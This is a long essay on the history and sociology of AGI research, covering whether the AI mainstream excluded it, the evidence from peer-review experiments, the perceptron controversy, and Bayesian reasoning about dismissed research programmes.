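The AAAI, the field's main society, held a symposium and published a special issue on human-level AI before the AGI community had its own conference. The three-day symposium, "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research", took place in October 2004 (listed in the bibliography dblp as *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004*). Two years later, the society's AI Magazine ran the special issue, *Vol. 27 No. 2* (2006), with an introduction of the same title. Nicholas Cassimatis, Erik Mueller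 and Patrick Winston of MIT edited it. Several of its seven articles openly named human-level AI as the goal. Cassimatis contributed "A Cognitive Substrate for Achieving Human-Level Intelligence", and Kenneth Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs called their system "A Step toward Human-Level AI".

Winston also introduced a special issue for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, he and Jacob Beal presented four papers by researchers who wanted AI systems with human-like breadth, flexibility and resilience.

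Machine learning had at least one such event, a workshop on building human-level AI that Andrew Ng says he co-organised at NeurIPS in the mid-2000s. He writes in his newsletter that AGI was controversial then, and that hype has since "made many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it". He compares AGI to cold fusion, which even responsible scientists once risked their reputations by discussing. By his account, the hype was worst several years after the workshop. Pei Wang, however, thinks the taboo was already easing in the mid-2000s. Both could be right if attitudes changed at different times in machine learning and in the rest of the field.

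A field can give a subject room in special issues and workshops without committing much to it. Guest editors choose the articles, and a workshop paper usually does little for its author's career. Papers with a general aim regularly passing ordinary review would be stronger evidence of openness. AAAI's *Integrated Intelligent Capabilities Special Track* came closer to that. It invited theoretical and experimental papers on systems that combine abilities such as vision, memory, language, planning and learning, but the organisers described the subject as integration and did not mention general intelligence. An AGI researcher could have submitted a paper there, perhaps after describing the work more modestly.

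The dates also weaken this evidence. The symposium, the workshop and the magazine issue all date from the years when, according to Wang, the subject was becoming less taboo, so they are as consistent with his account as with the mainstream's. They are weak evidence about the 1990s, although AI Magazine did print Nilsson's complaint in 1995.

Students could read about the subject in the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Google's Peter Norvig. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of an edition from the early 2000s, they write that most AI researchers take for granted that machines could act intelligently. They then answer the best-known arguments against this, including one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. He had argued that any formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove some statements that people can see are true. Russell and Norvig reply with the sentence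 "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true". They point out that everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, and that nobody thinks less of him because he can't. They also list the end of the human race among the possible risks from AI.

So the textbook did not teach students that AGI was impossible. But Russell and Norvig introduce the chapter by saying that the previous 25 chapters covered questions from AI itself and that this one covers "the philosopher's agenda". A student could easily conclude that human-like machine intelligence was possible in principle but not a job for AI researchers.

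### The AGI conferences

The University of Memphis hosted the first AGI conference in March 2008. According to the conference's own page, AGI-08 (2008), the organisers accepted 49 of 66 submissions (74%), and more than 130 people attended. NeurIPS accepted about 25% of its submissions in 2014 and drew 2,581 people. The AGI organisers probably set a lower standard, though they may have received unusually good papers. A lower standard would give a hiring committee a fair reason to count an AGI paper for less, whatever the committee thought of AGI.

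The conference organisers explained the field's narrowing in a way that was fairly generous to the mainstream. Mary-Anne Williams (2007), in a post headed *CFP*, circulated their first call for papers to a mailing list for researchers in knowledge representation, an established part of AI. In it, the organisers wrote that thinking machines had proved very difficult to build, so researchers had turned to specific tasks as steps towards them. A later call, which Klein (2007) sent from an address at Goertzel's company in a post also headed *CFP*, announced that the conference was "in cooperation with AAAI" and welcomed every approach, including ones the organisers had never heard of.

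Some of the papers listed in dblp's *AGI 2008* could probably have been published elsewhere. Two are by Ofer Arieli on technical questions in logic, including "Distance-Based Non-Deterministic Semantics", which he wrote with Anna Zamansky. Logicians have many other places to publish such work.

The second conference, AGI-09, had well-established speakers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, was to give the keynote, and John Laird of the University of Michigan was to chair a session on evaluating AGI systems. Selmer Bringsjord, who had contributed to the AAAI's 2004 symposium, was to chair a session on logic. The meeting was small partly because the organisers limited attendance to 150.

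By 2011 the Conference on Artificial General Intelligence drew more than 200 people. Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel, who wrote that the meeting had less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than earlier ones and felt more like normal science. In 2013 the organisers held the sixth conference in Beijing alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest. *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Pei Wang, 2013), published in AI Magazine, notes that the AAAI had cooperated with the series since 2008.

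The AAAI lent its name to the AGI conferences and printed reports about them, so it was probably not determined to keep AGI out. But this kind of cooperation can require little of a society. Referees for the AAAI's own conference could still have turned down the same sort of paper, and the existence of the AGI conference might even have made that easier, because a referee could tell himself that the paper would fit better there.

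Nobody seems to have asked the researchers where they first submitted the 49 papers, though it would help to know. If mainstream conferences had rejected most of the papers, the AGI conference would look like a place for work turned away elsewhere. If the researchers had submitted straight to Memphis, that would look more like a choice, although some may have done so because they expected mainstream conferences to reject them.

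### Grants and posts

Public money did go to work on general systems. In the 2000s DARPA paid SRI International, a research institute in California, and many university partners to build CALO, an office assistant meant to learn from experience, take advice, explain its actions and cope with surprises. In 2005 the agency began a programme on "biologically inspired cognitive architectures", designs for a whole mind based on what scientists knew about the human one. DARPA paid for the design stage but cancelled the programme before anyone built the systems, reportedly because it seemed too ambitious. DARPA later funded the attempt to build a brain-like machine that Nilsson described.

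The cancelled programme could support either side. If DARPA dropped it because it was too ambitious, general work lost funding for roughly the reason the accusers give. Yet the agency had first paid several teams to explain how they would do it, which is more consideration than most ideas get. Awards on this scale also tend to go to large, established institutions, so we can't infer from them how a small AGI group would have fared.

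People who worked openly on general intelligence also held academic posts. Laird was at Michigan, Winston at MIT, Wang at Temple, and Legg at University College London before DeepMind. This rules out a complete ban but not a partial one, because anyone whom departments turned away may have left the field and would not appear on a list like this one.

The evidence of refusals is only anecdotal. The closest thing to a case is still Goertzel's unnamed friend, who interviewed at Google and thought the company was simply more interested in his programming. Nobody seems to have published a referee's report or committee minutes showing that an applicant lost a grant or a job for naming AGI as the goal. Such records are usually confidential, so their absence is weak evidence that it never happened, but those who allege exclusion can't expect others to treat it as established either.

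Even a good collection of rejections would be hard to interpret, because rejection is normal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues note in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) that the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, approved fewer than one application in six, and the National Science Foundation one in four. At those rates, most AGI applicants would have failed even if every referee had been sympathetic. A small bias could still do a lot of damage. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon a third to a half of rejected projects, along with the line of research behind them.

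### Why a rejected paper proves little

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence, tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two committees, and both independently judged the same randomly chosen papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so nobody lost a place because of the experiment.

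The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated it with about five times as many papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

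In 2014 the committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly because they rejected the same ones. Both rejected 101 papers and both accepted only 22. One committee alone accepted another 21, and the other alone accepted another 22. Each committee therefore accepted about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 23.5% if they had picked papers at random. With so few papers, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 38% to 64%, but the much larger experiment gave almost the same result.

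Suppose that a paper is good enough for one committee to accept it. Another committee has about an even chance of rejecting it. If the author sends such a paper to three more committees like these, and each decides independently, the chance that all three reject it is at least one in eight:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The true figure is higher, because some of these papers are weaker than others and fail more often. An AGI researcher with three rejections in a row could therefore have a good paper and bad luck, or just a bad paper. In 2021, a paper that one committee had rejected had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

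Authors are poor judges of whether their papers were rejected unfairly. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?*, from the NeurIPS blog, reports that authors vastly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. If most authors expect to get in and most don't, many will feel unfairly treated, and those with an unpopular subject can easily blame the rejection on it.

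Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They found 680, of which 427 had appeared in other conferences or journals, including 72 at the AAAI's conference. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' scores had no relationship with later citations among accepted papers, but had a weak one among rejected papers. Reviewers were apparently better at identifying weak papers than at predicting which good ones would matter.

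None of this rules out reviewer bias against AGI. If all the reviewers disliked the subject equally, both committees would reject the same AGI papers, and that would count as agreement in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence defend inconsistency on similar grounds. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, because otherwise one type of paper might never be accepted. An AGI researcher facing reviewers who disagreed this much could at least resubmit elsewhere.

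### Whether referees mark down new ideas

The accusers could argue that AGI papers suffered from a general prejudice against unusual work. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this prejudice at an American medical school, where they helped run a real grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

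Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A librarian had tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustment for subject, presentation and the author's record. Scores rose slightly as proposals went from conventional to mildly new, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth.

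The evidence for the penalty of 2.67 points out of ten is weaker than the evidence for the study's other findings. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and they admit that very novel proposals may really have had worse prospects. They also had the necessary information about authors for only 689 of the scores, which came from at most 72 proposals, a small number for so many adjustments. Without any adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

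Boudreau and colleagues' finding about expertise is more secure because it rests on random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own speciality, and the gap between the most distant evaluators and the closest was about one point. The researchers think experts notice more faults. If the same is true in AI, harsh reviews of AGI papers by experts may not be a sign of hostility.

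In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Jian Wang (not Pei Wang), Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used citations instead of reviewers' marks. They took 661,643 papers from 2001, across all fields, and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to less likely combinations. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel. Compared with papers that had no new combinations, these papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field after 15 years, but they were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

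Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years. Citations from other fields eventually made them hits far more often than ordinary papers, but citations from their own field did not. They also appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) about 17% lower than that of the journals that published comparable papers.

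Resistance to new ideas among established researchers could produce this pattern, but so could the time people need to learn how to use an unfamiliar idea. Jian Wang and colleagues studied only published papers, so they couldn't see what journals had rejected. They counted a new combination only if someone used it again within three years. That sensibly removes accidents, but it also leaves out ideas that nobody picked up, so it may make novelty look more rewarding than it is. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) summarises related research on about 700,000 publications, which found that more novel papers spent longer with journals before publication, though the delay could reflect either resistance or careful reading.

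Better evidence about rejection suggests that novel papers are not rejected more often. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) used confidential files on more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. They also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it draws mainly on familiar sources but contains one very unusual combination, and editors seem to like such papers.

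If AI conferences work the same way, they might penalise the AGI community less for its aim than for breaking with the rest of the field's literature. A researcher who proposed a new theory of the whole mind, with new terms and few familiar comparisons, would have offered little that was conventional. But none of these studies looked at AI, and a paper can be fairly traditional or highly original whether its goal is AGI or spam filtering.

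### A test with matched papers

To test whether naming general intelligence as the goal hurts a paper, an investigator would have to vary the stated goal and keep everything else the same. The investigator could collect 50 unpublished papers of mixed quality, with their authors' permission, and prepare three versions of each that differ only in the title, the summary and a few sentences about motivation.

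A paper about a program that learns new board games from a few examples could be written in three versions. In the plain version, the researchers want to use less training data. In the AGI version, they want to build a machine with general intelligence, which would have to learn from few examples. In the third, they want a complete theory of how children learn, which is about as ambitious as AGI but doesn't involve building a general machine. Including this version would show whether reviewers dislike AGI in particular or ambitious aims of any kind. None of the versions should claim progress towards its larger aim, because a reviewer could fairly demand evidence for that.

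The investigator would assign the versions to reviewers at random, and no reviewer would see two versions of the same paper. Reviewers would agree in advance to take part in a study of reviewing, without knowing what varied. They would mark soundness and importance separately, give an overall score, and explain their marks in writing.

The study needn't be very large. When Cortes and Lawrence analysed the 2014 scores, they split the variation into three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it (1.28), how harsh each reviewer was in general (0.24), and each reviewer's personal opinion of the particular paper (1.27). Because every paper would appear in all three versions, its quality would cancel out, which leaves a variance of 0.24 + 1.27 = 1.51. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of reviews needed for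 each version is about

2 × 1.51 × 7.85 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 95

where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages. Two reviews of each version of the 50 papers would give 100 per version, or 300 in all. Half a point is worth detecting, since on the 2014 scale a 5 was just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 was just above it.

Those who accuse the field of closed-mindedness should predict that the AGI versions will score lower than both of the others. Someone who thinks the field's scepticism was earned should predict that naming AGI will make no difference, or that the papers about children's learning will be marked down just as much because reviewers distrust big promises of any kind.

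Separate marks for importance and soundness would help distinguish the attitudes that people call dismissal. Reviewers who rated the AGI versions as less important but equally sound would be rejecting the goal, which they are entitled to do. Rating identical experiments as less sound because the introduction mentioned AGI would be closed-minded by almost anyone's standard.

A study today might well find the opposite of what Wang and Goertzel would have predicted in 2006. Reviewers at companies trying to build AGI may prefer the AGI versions, which would support the newer complaint that AGI is now favoured. The investigator could also test the new complaint about method by adding pairs of proposals that promise the same result, one using a large language model and one not. These pairs would be harder to match, because the method affects how likely a project is to succeed.

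Since no new experiment can show how reviewers behaved in 1995 or 2005, the best substitute would be funders' archives, if funders opened them. An investigator could look for people who applied to the same funder twice within a few years, once naming human-level intelligence as the aim and once not, and compare the referees' scores. The two projects would differ in other ways, so the investigator would need many such pairs. If the accusers are right, the same people should have scored consistently lower when they named the goal, and some referees should have written down why.

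## The comparison with rebels who were proved right

Nobody has run such a test, but people who think the field treated AGI unfairly can also argue from history. Most AI researchers once dismissed neural networks, but a few kept working on them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun later shared the Turing Award for that work, and *Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, calls them "academic heretics who turned out to be right". If the field was wrong about them, perhaps it was also wrong about the people who wanted AGI.

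### The perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, showed reporters in Washington the perceptron, a program he had invented that learned from its mistakes. The US Navy was funding the research, and the New York Times headline began "New Navy Device Learns by Doing", according to Neuron Makers' *Genesis*.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the machine that Rosenblatt then built. It had a grid of 400 sensors and 512 "association units", each of which received input from up to 40 sensors. The association units sent signals to eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. An output unit added up its weighted signals and fired if the total passed a threshold. When it gave a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt claimed that if a correct set of weights existed,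 this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. He was right, though Marvin Minsky, who had been at high school with him, did not believe it at first.

Conference audiences came to enjoy watching the two men quarrel. Charles Rosen, who worked on a similar machine at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky was upset that a newcomer had become famous in a field Minsky himself had abandoned for lack of success. Rosen was not neutral, since Minsky thought Rosen's project was a waste of time too.

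Rosenblatt was more candid about the perceptron's weaknesses than his reputation suggests. He wrote in 1958 and again in 1962 that it classed two shapes as alike only if they covered much the same part of the grid. A perceptron trained to recognise a square on the left would not recognise the same square on the right.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at MIT in 1963, spent years working out what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in 1969 in the book *Perceptrons*.

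The simplest case has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and an output unit that should fire when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit fires when the total is greater than *t*, so it has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so *a* > *t*.
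- With only the second on, it must fire, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the middle two conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore can't find the right weights, because none exist.

Minsky and Papert used much the same contradiction to show that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each association unit receives input from only a small patch of the grid. A long figure in two pieces can be designed so that a change at either end would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave it in two pieces. For the perceptron to classify these figures correctly, either change alone must raise the total past the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, making both changes raises the total further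 still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

They also considered units that could look anywhere on the grid but only at a limited number of points. On a 100-by-100 grid, some units would have to look at many hundreds of points to decide whether a figure was connected. At least one unit would have to look at every point to tell whether the number of black squares was odd or even. An ordinary computer program could do both jobs easily.

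David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That is a good answer if the aim is to imitate human perception, as Rosenblatt's was, but it is less helpful if the aim is to build a machine that can learn whatever it needs to.

The more important reply was that these theorems applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the two-input problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it subtracts 2 from the total when it fires. With *a* and *b* both 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then gives the right answer in all four cases. Researchers already knew this, but nobody knew how to train a network with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension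 is sterile", and said that finding out whether they were right was an important research problem. Block complained that they had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure.

### How the argument ended

In the popular account, the book ended research in the field. *Genesis* refers to "Minsky's campaign that buried it", and Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons but "our book put a stop to those". Papert was more wary, calling the standard history "a romantic story" in which he had been assigned a role (*One AI or Many?*, Daily Papert).

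Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, found that most researchers had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had applied its methods to antennas and signal processing, where they worked well. Rosen's group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and went on to build a robot using symbolic methods, which rely on explicit facts and rules. Both groups had tried and failed to train networks with several layers.

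Rosenblatt carried on working on a machine called Tobermory, which was supposed to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say what it was. But he could not get the money for a large project. Marvin Denicoff, who worked for the Navy's research office, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book appeared, because he wasn't offering large practical benefits. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him there earlier, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

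This doesn't clear Minsky and Papert entirely, because they had argued their case in public for years before they published. They also wanted to influence funding. Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", partly because he thought money was being wasted on neural networks.

Olazaran concludes that the mathematics did not compel researchers to give up on neural networks as a whole. He attributes the critics' victory to powerful advantages, including the digital computer and the support of the growing symbolic school. In a later article, he argues that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from that school's rise and its acceptance as legitimate. He is right that people read far too much into the theorems. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for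 symbolic AI, but that absence is weak evidence when the main rival has lost its funding.

His more general claim is harder to accept. Following other sociologists of science, he holds that one side's technical superiority is the *result* of a controversy ending and so can't explain why it ended. He assumes this from the start rather than concluding it from his interviews. In his own history, capable people tried for years to train networks with several layers and failed, which is a good technical explanation for why the controversy ended.

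### The lean years

Researchers did find a training method, backpropagation, which measures the error at a network's output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, so that every weight can be corrected. Paul Werbos developed a version in the 1970s but met considerable resistance to using it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams developed it again and made it famous in 1986. The best evidence that the dismissal did harm is that a problem no one could solve in the 1960s had a solution for about a decade before AI researchers took it up.

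Hinton started working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when, he told Communications of the ACM, people thought he was "just completely crazy". LeCun remembers reading a paper of Hinton's that used coded language to get around the taboo. But the taboo was uneven. An interview with LeCun quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* calls neural networks "practically a dead field", then mentions that Hinton was on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, one of the establishment's main centres. The Navy's research office also paid for the California group behind the 1980s revival when, according to one of its officials, nobody was sure the work would amount to anything.

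After 1986 neural networks were fashionable again for some years. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and used backpropagation to train networks that could read handwriting, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Neural networks then fell out of favour again, as researchers turned to methods that were easier to train and to analyse mathematically. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Reviewers may have disliked the subject, or the people still working on it may have been submitting weaker papers.

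Bengio thinks neural network papers were rejected because of their subject. In an account reproduced in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, he says he had to twist his students' arms to make them work on neural networks. They were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers for it, and he says this happened quite a bit, "for all the wrong reasons". Although this is the recollection of someone whose side won, it is a supervisor's account of how the pressure on students worked, and the AGI accusers lack testimony of this kind.

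Around 2012, a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A rejection usually proves little, since two committees often disagree about the same paper. This one is more telling because the objection would have applied to any neural network, however well it worked.

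That same year Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the image-recognition contest with AlexNet. Each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. All five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, while Rosenblatt's machine, with 512 association units and eight outputs, can't have had more than 4,096.

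Most of the field changed its methods within a few years. Critics had expected large networks to get stuck during training at poor solutions that no small change could improve. LeCun says that this proved rare in big enough networks, and that experimental results, rather than theorems, convinced people. Hinton gives much of the credit to larger datasets and faster processors.

### What the case does for the accusers

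In 1969 the critics behaved fairly well by the standards of an open-minded field. They gave precise reasons that others could check, and they said their claim about larger networks was a guess. Much of the fault lies with those who repeated the guess as if it had been proved, although Minsky readily took the credit in 1981. The reviewers of the 2000s have less excuse, because networks could already read handwriting by then, but the field changed course quickly once the evidence was overwhelming.

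So AI researchers can neglect a good idea for decades, partly out of habit. The accusers can use this to refute the claim that experts would surely have noticed if general intelligence had been worth pursuing.

However, the rebels were not the AGI community, and they didn't think much of its forecasts. Hinton and Bengio both thought Shane Legg was pretty crazy to expect human-level AI so soon. As late as 2019, in the article celebrating their award, Bengio said that human-level AI might take "a very long time" and LeCun said that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. Someone who trusts the neural-network rebels because they were right about method has to explain why they sided with the mainstream on AGI.

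Minsky was also on both sides. He worked on neural networks, then turned against them and became the establishment figure in that story, but he was the rebel when he called AI brain-dead in 2003. Whether someone is a rebel depends on who has the funding and the posts at the time, so it is weak evidence of whether they are right.

### Rebels who were wrong

AI has had many rebels who turned out to be wrong, but they are easy to forget because people seldom talk about them. Douglas Lenat's Cyc never began to learn by itself, as he had promised it would. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, working at a research institute in Japan, set out to evolve an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, and to use a smaller one to control a robot kitten. The project closed in 2001 without producing a working controller.

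Outside AI, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. A few believers have kept working on it, and they too can say that the establishment laughs at them.

A closer parallel is Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Olazaran compares the attack on Weber with the attack on Rosenblatt. One of Weber's opponents set out to kill his findings as fast as possible, and another scientist called it "a sort of a holy crusade". Minsky and Papert's hostility sounds much the same. But Weber's critics were right, because his detector was nowhere near sensitive enough. The waves were worth looking for, as Weber believed, but physicists didn't detect them until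 2015, with a different and far more sensitive kind of instrument. Weber and Rosenblatt were treated with similar rudeness, so nobody could have used it to tell whose claims would hold up.

### How much a dismissal tells you

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight a dismissal should carry:

P(right | dismissed) = P(dismissed | right) × P(right) ÷ P(dismissed)

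The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that 5% of bold research programmes are right, and that the mainstream dismisses 60% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly bad mainstream, which rejects most of the good ideas it meets. Out of 1,000 programmes:

| | Dismissed | Not dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
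| Wrong | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 dismissed programmes, 30 are then right, or about 3.4%. Before the mainstream gave its opinion, the chance that a programme was right was 5%. Being dismissed is therefore a bad sign, even though a historian could fill a book with true stories about the 30 vindicated rebels.

Dismissal counts in an idea's favour only if the mainstream dismisses right ideas *more often* than wrong ones. If we swap the two rates, so that it dismisses 90% of the right programmes and 60% of the wrong ones, dismissal raises a programme's chance of being right from 5% to about 7.3%. This could happen in a field where correct new ideas threaten more people's work than foolish ones do. But somebody would have to show that it does happen, and a list of famous rebels isn't enough, because it leaves out the 855 wrong programmes that were also dismissed.

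If the mainstream rejects every bold idea without looking, or rejects them at random, then it dismisses right and wrong ideas at the same rate, and the chance that a rejected idea is right stays at 5%. So even if the accusers proved that the field had refused AGI any hearing, that would give us a reason to ignore the field's verdict, but no reason to believe the opposite.

Hinton advises young researchers to follow their intuitions when others say they are wrong. If your intuitions are good, he says, you should follow them, and if they are bad, "it doesn't matter what you do". This is encouraging but not quite right. Of the 885 dismissed researchers in the example, 855 would spend their careers on a mistake, and many of them could have done something useful by joining someone else's project.

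Even if a field's rebels are probably wrong, refusing to fund any of them can be foolish. With a success rate of about one in 30, funding every dismissed programme would be worthwhile if a success were worth more than 30 times the average programme's cost.

Results should change people's minds much more than dismissals do. Suppose a right programme is ten times as likely as a wrong one to produce a striking early success. Such a success then raises the chance that a dismissed programme is right from 3.4% to about 26%. LeCun's handwriting-recognition networks were a better reason to take him seriously in 1995 than anything his reviewers said about him.

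### Whether fields wait for funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to define the small subfields each had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent researchers had not died.

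After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years this had made up for the loss. The rise was steepest among the most-cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1% by citations, and there was no rise in the bottom quarter. Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but they brought newer ideas and mostly didn't cite the star.

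Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Collaborators may have done so after a star's death, since outsiders entered less where more of these collaborators sat on grant panels, but that part of the evidence is weaker.

This study is the accusers' best evidence that a field can be closed without anyone rejecting anything, since a journal has no record of outsiders who never submit a paper. But it doesn't show that the stars were wrong, or that science as a whole lost out. The newcomers wrote correspondingly less in their old fields, and Azoulay and colleagues say that gatekeeping may even help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions. They also warn against applying the results to fields that are organised differently. Earlier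 studies had found little sign that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

Neural networks, at least, won acceptance while their critics Minsky and Papert were still alive. Both lived until 2016, four years after the contest that changed researchers' minds. Rosenblatt, the rebel in this case, had died at the critical moment.

### Whether the AGI rebels were right about the goal

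The AGI community said that researchers should aim at general intelligence directly. DeepMind did so from its founding in 2010, and OpenAI did from 2015. Both went on to build some of the most general AI systems anyone has made. This refutes the view that a serious laboratory couldn't have AGI as its stated aim, and counts against the view, common in 2005, that the only useful way to work on general intelligence was to work on its parts.

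It is harder to say how much the aim of building AGI contributed. That aim probably made OpenAI's founders more willing to spend heavily on a single network. But others, including the transformer's designers at Google, were moving in the same direction without talking about AGI, and they might have reached similar results a few years later.

The comparison should also include laboratories that had the same aim and failed. Vicarious, a Californian company founded in the same year as DeepMind, wanted to build machines with general human-like intelligence by copying principles of the brain. It had famous investors and plenty of money, but it ended up making software for warehouse robots, and Google's parent company bought it in 2022. Neither DeepMind's success nor Vicarious's failure shows on its own whether aiming at AGI works. Together they suggest that the aim isn't enough without a method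 that improves with more resources.

The success of these laboratories also does not show that funders should have backed AGI in 2005. The 2012 network ran on two graphics cards, and Nvidia only made such cards easy to program for general computing in 2007. The photograph collection that the network learned from did not exist until 2009. A generous grant in 2005 might have produced many good ideas but a machine too small to show that any of them worked. Yovits thought the same would have happened if the Navy had given Rosenblatt more money.

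### Whether they were right about the method

DeepMind and OpenAI succeeded with methods from mainstream machine learning. They used neural networks, backpropagation and reinforcement learning, and tested their systems on benchmarks. The AGI community's designs were very different. Sutskever went from Hinton's laboratory to Google and then helped to found OpenAI.

Pei Wang has been developing his, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), since the 1980s. It is built for situations in which knowledge and time are short, so nothing it believes is ever final. Each belief carries two numbers. Its *frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports it, and its *confidence* depends on how much evidence there is:

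frequency = supporting evidence ÷ all evidence

confidence = all evidence ÷ (all evidence + 1)

If NARS has seen four ravens and all were black, its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. Seeing a white raven then lowers the frequency to 0.8 but raises the confidence to 0.83, because the system now has more evidence. NARS can reason with such beliefs, combine them and revise them at any time.

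Ben Goertzel and his colleagues released OpenCog in 2008 as free software that anyone could work on. It stores knowledge in one large network of linked concepts. Several different programs work on this network together, including one that reasons with probabilities and one that evolves small programs by trial and error. Goertzel hoped that when one program got stuck, the others would help. He and his collaborators have since been rebuilding the system under the name OpenCog Hyperon.

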